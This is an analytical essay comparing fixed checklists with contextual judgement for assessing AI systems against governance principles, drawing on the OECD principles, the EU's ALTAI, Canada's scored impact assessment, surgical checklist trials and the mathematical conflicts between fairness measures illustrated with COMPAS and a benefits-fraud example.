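# Checklists and Contextual Judgement in Assessing AI Systems Against Governance Principles

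## What it means to assess an AI system against a principle

Governments, companies and international bodies have published many lists of principles for artificial intelligence. According to these lists, AI should be fair, someone should answer for what it does, and it should respect democratic values. A governance principle is a value of this kind that the public expects an AI system to respect. Assessing a system against a principle means deciding whether the system meets it, given who uses the system and for what purpose. The assessor is whoever makes that decision, such as a welfare office examining its own fraud-detection software or an outside auditor examining the same software.

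Assessors can judge an AI system against a principle in two broad ways. One is a checklist, a fixed list of items or questions written in advance, which they answer in the same form for every system. The other is a contextual assessment, in which they use the system's purpose, its setting and the people it affects to work out what the principle requires, and then judge whether the system meets it. The people affected are all those whose lives the system's outputs change, including the many who never use it and may not know it exists.

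### Where the principles came from

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents setting out ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

Two lists of principles from the spring of 2019 carry unusual official weight. One is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries. The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The first of its five principles concerns inclusive growth and well-being. The second asks for respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy.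 The other three cover transparency and explainability; safety, security and robustness; and accountability. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The OECD counts 47 adherents.

Member governments revised the text in 2023 to update the definition of an AI system, and again more broadly in May 2024. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* reports that the 2024 revision changed the heading of the second principle from "Human centered values and fairness" to one that names democratic values. The OECD lists nine values or pairs of values under that heading, including non-discrimination, freedom, dignity, privacy, social justice and labour rights, but does not rank them.

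The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came out six weeks before the OECD text. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body of 52 people, wrote the guidelines and received more than 500 comments on the first draft. The guidelines set seven requirements. The first, human agency and oversight, means that people should stay in control of AI systems. The other six ask that the systems be robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly, benefit society and the environment, and have someone accountable for them. The group also wrote questions for each requirement and tested them with organisations in the second half of 2019. In July 2020 it published the resulting *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment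 checklist. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes the guidelines into account.

The two lists overlap a good deal, as do the others. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all of them. These counts overstate the agreement, because each groups many terms under one heading. "Justice and fairness" covers the absence of bias, diversity, accessibility and redress. Some issuers meant that developers should clean up their data, while others meant that people should be able to appeal against a decision or that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. Democracy is not one of the survey's eleven headings and appears only in scattered remarks under transparency and justice, so the OECD's phrase "democratic values" had less basis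 in common usage than "fairness" did.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) report in *Responsible AI* that over 160 sets of AI principles have been published. They describe a persistent "principles-to-practices gap", in which the principles stay abstract while organisations need operational guidance.

### From principle to verdict

In either kind of assessment, the assessor starts with a principle, turns it into a criterion, collects evidence and reaches a verdict. A criterion is a statement specific enough for evidence to show whether a system meets it. For example, the principle "Recruitment software should be fair" could become the criterion "Among applicants who meet the job requirements, the software shortlists women and men at rates no more than five percentage points apart." The evidence might be six months of shortlists, and the verdict might be a pass, a refusal or permission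 with conditions.

The result depends mostly on the second step. Another assessor might take fairness to require that any rejected applicant can have a person reconsider the application within two weeks. The same software could meet one criterion and fail the other, though both reflect meanings of fairness found in the published guidelines. Measurement specialists use the word "construct" for the quality that a measurement is meant to capture. Here the construct is fairness, and the gap in shortlisting rates stands in for it. The gap can be tiny even when the system treats people unfairly in a way that nobody measured.

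Writing the principle into law does not remove the choice. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that a statutory demand for "fairness" stays underspecified until someone picks a criterion. They want whoever picks it to justify the choice for the context, to document what it sacrifices and to let the affected people contest it. (The sacrifice is real, since several standard mathematical criteria for fairness usually cannot all hold at once.)

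Checklists and contextual assessments differ at this second step. A checklist's criteria are fixed before anyone knows the case, while a contextual assessor sets them during the case. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes one way to do this. Evaluators collect the concerns of the people who will run the system, answer for it or live with its results, then turn those concerns into named constructs with observable signs. The paper illustrates the method, but does not test it, with the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants AI software to help it screen job applicants. Under "accountability", this operator is concerned with whether the tool shifts liability onto frontline workers, whereas a general list might have asked only whether the operator had named a responsible manager.

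Setting the criterion during a case is different from setting it after the results are in. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of the field, Miranda Bogen (2025) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, recommends that evaluators define the range of acceptable results before they run a test. A contextual assessor can follow that rule by studying the setting, committing to a criterion, and then gathering evidence. An assessor who skips the commitment can fit the criterion to the results. A checklist prevents this as long as nobody rewrites the list.

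### The model and the deployed system

Suppose a city uses a model to score households that receive benefits by how likely their payments are to be wrong. The model flags 1,000 households. The payments are wrong for 600 of them and correct for the other 400, which are false positives.

Suppose a caseworker rings each flagged household and offers help with the paperwork. The 400 get a phone call they did not need. Now suppose the city instead opens a fraud investigation into each household, demands bank statements and holds back payments until the inquiry ends. The 400 are now honest people under suspicion, and some of them cannot pay the rent, although the model, the data and the error rate are the same. The harm from missing a household also changes. When the city is offering help, a household that the model misses goes without it, and that may be the worst mistake the system makes. When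 the city is looking for fraud, a miss costs the treasury money but leaves the household alone. A checklist item that caps the share of false positives would give the same result for both uses, but one cap is unlikely to be right for both.

Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that the errors a fairness criterion should equalise between groups depend on the decision being made. Equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while equal rates of false positives matter most for a decision to detain someone, because each false positive is a person in custody who would not have offended. The problem grows with models that have no single purpose. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that a model which appears fair in one use may do harm in another, depending on the population, the decision and how an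 organisation builds the model into its other systems.

Assessing an AI system against a principle means assessing the deployed system, which is the AI model together with the people, rules and work routines through which an organisation uses it, because little can be concluded from the model alone. Some official definitions are narrower. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This leaves out the people who work with the system, such as caseworkers, although the OECD's principles do place duties on the organisations that deploy and operate AI.

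Examining the machine alone misses some of what the people and routines contribute. In the hiring example, Holmes and colleagues point out that ranking software influences reviewers through the order of applications as well as the scores. A reviewer with too many applications to read may simply take the ones at the top, which tests of the model's accuracy would not detect.

*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) finds a gap of this sort in existing principles, checklists and documentation standards, which mostly concern the AI system or the organisation that develops and manages it and pay less attention to the institution that receives it. This gap reflects how people have written checklists so far. A checklist can include items about staffing and appeals, and ALTAI covers human oversight and redress. But a checklist's author cannot know whether the city that fills it in plans to send help or investigators.

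### Enforceable items or an easier substitute

Defenders of fixed items argue first that they are easier to enforce. A regulator can show that a company failed a named test with a threshold, but has little to point to when a company ordered to be fair replies that it already is. Bogen finds that assessment against a defined standard can be highly effective at producing action, because a failed test can trigger compulsory repairs or keep a product off the market. As an example of a missing standard, she describes the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits every year, each ending in a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platforms have no concrete expectations to meet on how to handle specific risks, and Bogen expected in early 2025 that this would make it hard to get them to intervene.

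Another weakness of open-ended inquiry is that it tends to favour the organisation being assessed. Without set questions, an organisation that assesses itself can avoid the topics most likely to embarrass it, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging the result inadequate.

The opposing view is that checklist items replace the principle with something easier. The company works on passing the test, and nobody comes back to ask whether the system is fair. Holmes and colleagues warn of "brittle proxies", measures that look rigorous but stop measuring what they should. Bogen sees the value of defined standards but cautions against jumping too early to specific metrics that can hide important concerns. She cites an open-ended study in which social scientists worked with the developers of a health-care AI system as a hospital adopted it. The study showed how much depended on the nurses,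 who interpreted the system's recommendations and passed them on. Before the study, the developers might not have thought to include a checklist item about nurses.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) partly agrees with both sides, arguing that people need indicators and procedures to apply principles, but that documentation cannot replace a justified choice between competing values.

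To some extent, supporters of checklists worry about what happens after the verdict, while supporters of contextual judgement worry about whether the verdict is right. A limit on the gap in shortlisting rates between groups can be easy to enforce and still be a poor guide to fairness. A contextual study can be entirely correct without anyone being required to act on it.

Most real methods lie somewhere in between. Bogen arranges them on a spectrum from broad to narrow. The broadest is exploratory work, such as interviews with communities that a system might affect. Structured reviews against a fixed list of harms come next, followed by focused studies of one harm, such as a system's effect on elections, and then the measurement of a single metric. She treats the assessor's independence as a separate matter. Insiders and outsiders can each do broad or narrow work.

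ALTAI sits in the middle of that range. After the trial period, the expert group moved the list towards fixed criteria by shortening the questions and using fewer adjectives open to interpretation. The group also lets organisations pick the elements that suit their system and add others, which leaves room for contextual judgement. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the 2024 revision of the OECD principles, calls them "a critical checklist" but also describes them as flexible enough for countries with very different circumstances.

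Other methods produce documents whose headings can be the same for every system, but the assessor has to work out nearly all the content afresh each time. An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may help or harm, how much, and what the organisation will do about it. Some focus on human rights and test whether any interference with those rights is proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal in a stated setting.

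## How checklists work and what they do well

Everyone who uses a given checklist answers the same questions. Most items in AI checklists are steps the assessor confirms, questions the assessor answers in writing, or questions whose answers earn points.

### Steps, written answers and points

In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI mainly asks organisations to confirm that they have taken certain steps. It asks, for example, whether they ensured a "stop button" or some other way to abort an operation safely, whether the people who oversee the system have had specific training in how to do so, and whether independent third parties can audit it. Many of these items follow a question about risk. For example, an organisation that thinks users might rely on its system too much then answers a question about procedures to prevent that.

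A colleague can check some of these answers by pressing the button or asking for the training records. Other yes-or-no items leave almost nothing to check. One such item is whether the organisation considered a mechanism for involving the widest possible range of stakeholders in design and development, and a team could truthfully answer yes after considering one for five minutes and rejecting it.

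Weak reasoning is easier to spot in a written answer than behind a "yes", provided that someone reads the answer and knows enough to object. ALTAI has a few questions that call for written answers, such as which environmental impacts the organisation has identified and how long it will supply security updates. The *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio and colleagues, which came out of research at Microsoft, consists largely of prompts for discussion and documentation. It follows a product through six stages, from the first idea to its use after launch. At the first stage, the team describes the system's purpose and the people it might harm, and considers whether the system should exist at all. At the second, the team defines its fairness criteria and decides how to assess them and how much deviation to accept. The checklist has no thresholds of its own. A team that finds a harm it cannot reduce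 has to document why and consider abandoning the project.

The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and Madaio and colleagues warn that completing the items on their checklist will not guarantee fairness.

An organisation that completes the online version of ALTAI receives recommendations and a chart showing how far its system meets each requirement, based on its own answers, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*. The chart is only meant to help the organisation find areas to improve, whereas in Canada a score has consequences.

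### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department mitigates it, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version.

The risk answers can add up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these. Questions about impact account for 52, and cover matters such as effects on people's rights, health and income and whether the decision is reversible. The rest of the points come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation answers can add up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 for other safeguards, such as audit trails, privacy protection and a way to challenge decisions.

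The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project in one of four impact levels. The department faces stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement at higher levels. Other duties, such as testing, legal consultation and offering people recourse, apply at every level.

Mitigation changes the score only if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, in which case it deducts 15% from the raw risk score. Suppose a system scores 98 out of 169 points, or 58%, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 83.3, or 49.3%, and the system drops to Level II, "moderate impact".

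| Impact level | Score | Raw scores that the deduction moves down a level |
|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | none |
| II, moderate impact | 26–50% | 26–29% |
| III, high impact | 51–75% | 51–58% |
| IV, very high impact | 76–100% | 76–88% |

The rule gives departments a very uneven incentive to add safeguards. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one more point earns the whole deduction. For a system with a raw score of 70%, the deduction lowers the score to 59.5%, which is still Level III, so the department's duties don't change. The incentive is strongest for a project just above a boundary, where a few favourable answers about safeguards can release the department from stricter review. That may be fair if the safeguards work, but the points come from the department's own answers. A department could also score zero on consultation and still earn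 the deduction from the other 67 points.

The treatment of missing information seems to me a worse flaw.

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but for risk questions it lets a department make its system look safer by not finding out about a harm.

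Parts of the procedure discourage careless answers. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. They publish the final results, which anyone can read, and must review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that helps manage a claims workload list a raw score of 30 points and a mitigation score of 29. This put the system at Level I, with no requirement for peer review or notice.

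A level determines which duties a department has, but does not always specify how well it must perform them. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive behind the questionnaire, told Canadian parliamentarians that people implementing the directive had looked for a standard to meet and that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca.

### The evidence from surgery

Much of the appeal of checklists comes from medicine. One prominent AI ethics checklist drew on the surgeon Atul Gawande's writing about medical checklists, according to *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020). Gawande was also one of the researchers behind the best-known trial of a surgical checklist.

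*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the trial of a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team stops three times: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, team members confirm items aloud. They check the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and count the needles and sponges.

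The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff also skipped fewer steps. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, and appropriate use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%.

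Why patients did better is less clear. One hospital carried out all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after it introduced the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the pauses and introductions improved teamwork there, or perhaps something other than the checklist changed. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and they acknowledge that staff may have performed better because they knew they were being studied. However, the fall in complications remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for whether an observer had been in the operating room.

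A much larger test came in Ontario, which required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist from July 2010. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares 109,341 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have reduced deaths a little, but it did not halve them.

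Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought that Ontario's surgical teams had probably not used the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial in which he wrote that whoever keeps the records will make sure every box is ticked. Hospitals had reported 98% compliance, but without observers in the operating rooms, nobody knew the true figure. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said that the checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes training and support. He pointed to a Michigan project on infections in intensive care, where hospitals spent five months on training and data collection before they began.

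According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Gawande objected that the Ontario study had too few operations, that its cases were not complex enough and that three months was too short. These objections are not very convincing, because the study included about 28 times as many operations as the 2009 study, which had found a large effect within months. Urbach and colleagues also found no significant benefit among emergency patients, who are at higher risk.

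Another explanation is that Ontario had less to gain. PSNet notes that Ontario's hospitals started with death and complication rates similar to those earlier studies had found after the checklist was introduced. The 2009 results partly fit this explanation, since the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the hospitals in poorer countries, while the fall from 0.9% to 0.6% in richer countries was not significant. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* later reported almost 30% lower odds of death with the list at a Chilean hospital, even though the hospital describes its standards as high for the country.

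Urbach and colleagues suspect that the early studies overestimated the benefit. Many items were already standard practice in North America, and the halving of deaths was a larger reduction than earlier research suggested even perfect care could achieve. They also note that teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, so a study that counts only patients with a completed list leaves out many of those most likely to die. This last criticism applies less to Haynes and colleagues, who enrolled consecutive patients and included those whose teams missed steps.

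*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the WHO checklist, found mixed results. In one American study it covers, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths did not fall. The checklist probably helps most where staff often miss important steps, and the 2009 figures are probably too optimistic for hospitals where they rarely miss them.

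### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The surgical checklist had several advantages. The people who wrote it knew which steps protect patients, the team could see whether each step was complete, and the operation could wait if one was not.

Some items on AI checklists have a similar basis, because engineers know how to log a system's decisions, test a fallback and tell users that they are talking to a machine. But while surgeons had trials showing that antibiotics given at the right time prevent infections, no comparable set of steps reliably makes a hiring system fair. Madaio and colleagues argue that people often disagree about what fairness means, so there may be no agreed technical actions to turn into yes-or-no questions. They see a better model in structural engineering, where checklists are used to ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, though they found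 little research on whether those checklists work.

It is also harder to observe whether an item on an AI checklist has been completed. Everyone in an operating room can hear the nurse confirm the sponge count, but only the people in the meeting may know whether a product team "considered" the diversity of its users, and they may remember it differently. Items such as testing a stop button or finding an appeals form are much easier to observe.

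Whether work stops for a checklist depends on the organisation. Surgeons have an obvious moment to pause before making an incision, which is irreversible. Software teams can release a product in stages and change it later, which makes it easy to put off fixing a problem. One engineer told Madaio and colleagues, "I get paid to go fast," and explained that competitors released updates every week. But companies can choose to create a stopping point. Another participant recalled that teams at their company used to ship products despite accessibility problems but now "definitely block shipping".

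### What practitioners wanted and feared

Madaio and colleagues developed their fairness checklist with people who would have to use one. They recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. They began with 14 interviews, in which they showed participants a surgical checklist but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, the researchers and others at Microsoft drafted a list from existing checklists and earlier research. The researchers then held 27 workshops in two rounds, where participants suggested changes on sticky notes and put coloured dots beside items that would be particularly easy or difficult. After the first round, the researchers revised the list and drew storyboards of it being used well and badly, which they showed to participants in the second.

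Most fairness work at these companies depended on individuals who cared about it. Engineers might notice a problem and discuss it with whoever sat nearby. Frequently raising concerns could damage a person's reputation, and one participant admitted to being "the annoying squeaky wheel about too many things". Participants wanted a formal process that would protect these people. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, which lets someone stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. They also thought fairness would get time and money only once it was official, because "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes", as one participant said.

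Participants wanted the list to fit the way they already worked. Many AI ethics checklists have a section for each principle, but the researchers arranged theirs by stage of development and tied the items to existing meetings, such as design reviews and the final review before launch. Participants also asked for templates, worked examples and the freedom to adapt the list to their product.

Practitioners' main fear was that a list would make fairness look like a matter of compliance. One warned that highly procedural processes produce "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another expected teams to game any item with a numerical threshold, which is one reason the final list has none. Yet some of the same practitioners wanted managers to include fairness in the metrics they use to judge teams. One imagined a vice-president seeing a red, yellow or green rating for each product manager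 every quarter. Such ratings would probably invite the gaming that participants feared.

Participants found it especially difficult to seek the views of people a system might affect and to monitor fairness after launch. Most thought they lacked the resources or methods to seek those views. Teams already tracked speed, revenue and user numbers after launch, but typically not fairness, even when they had assessed it beforehand. The researchers kept the checklist items for both tasks anyway. These items bear most directly on the deployed system, so a team that skips them will learn more about its model than about how the system affects people.

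The study is good evidence of what practitioners expected from a checklist, though the researchers recruited them largely through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people interested in fairness. The study did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer.

### The case for checklists

Skilled people forget things they know well. The surgical teams in the 2009 study knew that antibiotics prevent infection, but before the checklist they gave them appropriately only 56% of the time. AI teams also face the problem of not knowing what to look for. One participant told Madaio and colleagues that "people don't know what to ask". Someone who carefully studies the setting in which a system is used can still forget to check whether anyone can switch the system off.

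A fixed list also sets a minimum that does not depend on the assessor's energy or the project's deadline, and assessors can still require more where the risks are greater. In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, advises organisations to tailor oversight to the context and the level of risk. But in all cases it wants them to define oversight clearly, document it and support it with training and technical safeguards.

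Common questions let readers compare systems. A reader of two Canadian assessments can see which department consulted the public and which gives people a way to challenge decisions. Two open-ended studies by different assessors might not cover the same topics. However, the comparison is useful only if the answers are informative. In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance with the surgical checklist, which gave patients little help in choosing between them.

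A checklist costs little to introduce. All eight hospitals in the WHO study introduced the list within a month, and only two of its safety measures required significant resources, which the hospitals already had. Doing it well costs more, and Leape said that if he ran a state's health system he would ask the legislature for $10 million to put this one practice in place, though he expected the state to get the money back. Even so, organisations that could not pay for a long study of their users can afford a list of questions. Participants from start-ups told Madaio and colleagues that they had no formal process for any part of software development and would find a checklist useful for suggesting what to ask.

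Finally, a completed checklist gives people inside and outside the organisation something definite to challenge. A junior designer can point to an unanswered item without accusing a colleague of not caring about fairness. Or suppose a benefits office publishes an answer saying that claimants can appeal against automated decisions, and a claimant finds that it has no appeals process. The claimant can show that this answer is false without having to prove that the whole system is unfair.

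## Turning fairness and accountability into items that can be checked

People broadly agree on what an appeals process looks like, so a claimant can show that a benefits office doesn't have one. They agree much less about fairness. Before a team can tick a fairness item, someone has to define fairness for the system, choose a measurable proxy for it, collect the data and decide how large a gap to tolerate. The completed form shows the tick but usually none of these decisions.

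### From a construct to a number

Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' measurement methods to computer systems. Anyone who measures a construct has to choose observable things to stand in for it and make assumptions about how they relate to it. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measurements capture the construct.

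One of their examples comes from American health care, where some models are meant to choose the patients who would benefit most from programmes that provide extra care. The developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs and measured need by the cost of care. But people who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick people who get it easily. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. The model could still have passed a test of how well it predicted costs.

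A measure also needs to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores and gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, like bathroom scales that always add five kilograms.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to the earlier hiring criterion, which requires software to shortlist qualified women and men at rates no more than five percentage points apart.

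| Aspect | What an assessor could ask about the shortlisting gap |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible to people who know the hiring process? |
| Content validity | Does the gap cover everything that fairness means here, or does it leave out, say, disabled applicants? |
| Convergent validity | Do systems with a small gap also do well on other, established measures of fairness? |
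| Discriminant validity | Does the gap partly reflect something else, such as which jobs women apply for? |
| Predictive validity | Does the gap predict related outcomes, such as successful discrimination complaints? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit well-founded expectations, for example that hiding applicants' names narrows the gap? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once the employer uses the measure? Do recruiters add women to the shortlist whom they never intend to hire? |

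Few of these questions have a yes-or-no answer. Jacobs and Wallach write that construct validity "is not a yes/no box to be checked", because it is always a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to a newer kind of system, language models that researchers use to judge other models' output.

Content validity is especially hard to establish for fairness, which Jacobs and Wallach call an "essentially contested" construct. Fairness has several meanings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. Suppose two engineers agree that qualified women and men should have the same chance of being shortlisted, but disagree about whether exam results or work samples show who is qualified. Evidence could help settle this dispute because it is about measurement. If one of them instead believes that fairness means giving every rejected applicant a hearing, they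 disagree about values, and data on shortlists won't resolve that.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many well-known disputes over fairness measures are disputes about values, such as whether a system should treat similar individuals alike or treat groups alike. A system can have identical error rates for women and men and still reject a woman while accepting a man with the same qualifications. When researchers argue about these values in mathematical terms, the people the system affects have little chance of joining in.

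### Two fairness items, one system

The most famous of these disputes concerns COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant in the American courts is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who had not reoffended, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

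Both findings were true of the same software. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with a formula:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The symbols are easiest to follow in the earlier example of a city whose model flags households that may be receiving the wrong benefit payments. For each group of households:

- p, the base rate, is the share of all households whose payments are wrong.
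- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged households whose payments are wrong.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of households with wrong payments that the model misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of households with correct payments that the model flags anyway.

The formula follows from counting households. In a group of N households, pN have wrong payments, and the model flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones, so a PPV of 80% means one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1−p)N households whose payments are correct gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

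Now suppose the city has two groups of 1,000 households. The model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both, but wrong payments are more common in group A, perhaps because more people there have irregular wages.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households with wrong payments (base rate) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Wrong payments that the model misses (FNR) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
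| Flags that are correct (PPV) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Correct payments that the model flags (FPR) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

In the formula, group A's false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and group B's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

A checklist might contain the item "Flags are equally likely to be correct in every group." The city can truthfully tick it. Another checklist might contain "Households with correct payments are equally likely to avoid a flag in every group." The city fails this one badly, since a household in group A that has done nothing wrong is four times as likely to come under suspicion. It would also fail an item on whether the model flags the same share of each group, because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. (The impact ratio used in New York's audits of hiring software is a comparison of this last type.)

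Unless the city improves the model, it cannot fix the second item without making something else worse. It could, for example, investigate only one in four of the flagged households in group A, chosen at random. It would investigate about 125 households, 25 of them wrongly, which would lower the false positive rate to 5%. Of the flags it acts on, 80% would still be correct. But the city would catch only 100 of the 500 wrong payments in group A and miss 80% of them, compared with 20% in group B.

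### When the conflict disappears

The conflict goes away if the base rates are equal, because groups with the same p, PPV and FNR must also have the same FPR. It also goes away if the model never flags a household wrongly, because 1−PPV and the FPR are then zero in every group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It considers three conditions. First, the scores should be accurate within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to have the property being predicted. Second, people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do not have the property should also get the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold together only if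 the property is equally common in both groups or the system predicts perfectly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two special cases. In the benefits example, if the base rates were 22% and 20% instead of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%. The system would then pass a checklist item that tolerated a gap of one percentage point. How serious the conflict is therefore depends on the population, which the author of a general checklist does not know.

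Getting rid of the software would not help either, because Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to scores from human decision-makers. A contextual assessor faces the same mathematical constraint as someone with a checklist, but can at least find out the base rates before choosing a measure.

Those base rates may not measure offending accurately. In the data from Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. However, as Jacobs and Wallach note, COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Some people commit crimes without being arrested, and the police arrest some people who have committed none.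 If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates. The formula would still be correct about arrests, but it would not show that the groups offend at different rates.

Similarly, the city may know which payments are wrong only for households it has already investigated, and if it has searched harder in group A, it will have found more errors there. Before accepting an unequal error rate as unavoidable, an assessor should ask how anyone knows the base rates.

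### Choosing a measure for a use

There are good arguments for each measure. If flags were correct 80% of the time in one group and 50% in another, a caseworker would have a reason to take the second group's flags less seriously, and so to treat two households with the same flag differently because of their group. Equal PPV removes that reason. But a household with correct payments might reasonably object that its chance of being investigated should not depend on how many of its neighbours have wrong payments.

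The harm from the unequal false positive rates depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high-risk one penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between groups in average penalty then equals the gap in false positive rates times the extra penalty. Suppose the city suspends payments for eight weeks whenever the model flags a household. Households with correct payments lose an average of 1.6 weeks' money in group A and 0.4 weeks' in group B. If a flag instead leads to an offer of help, misses matter most, and the model misses 20% of the households with wrong payments in each group. The model therefore looks fair enough to use for offering help, but using it to suspend payments would be hard to defend.

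In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) contrast screening CVs with detaining defendants, a contrast similar to the one Darapaneni and colleagues draw. They conclude that the choice between conflicting definitions of fairness cannot be made mathematically and has to be based on the social context.

I think context does more to narrow the choice than to settle it. Two people can know exactly what a flag leads to and still disagree. One may want the city to search wherever it will find the most errors, because the money belongs to taxpayers, while the other may refuse to let honest people in one group bear most of the burden. A city cannot calculate the answer, but it can consult people and explain its choice. Amsterdam had to make such a choice for its own welfare model.

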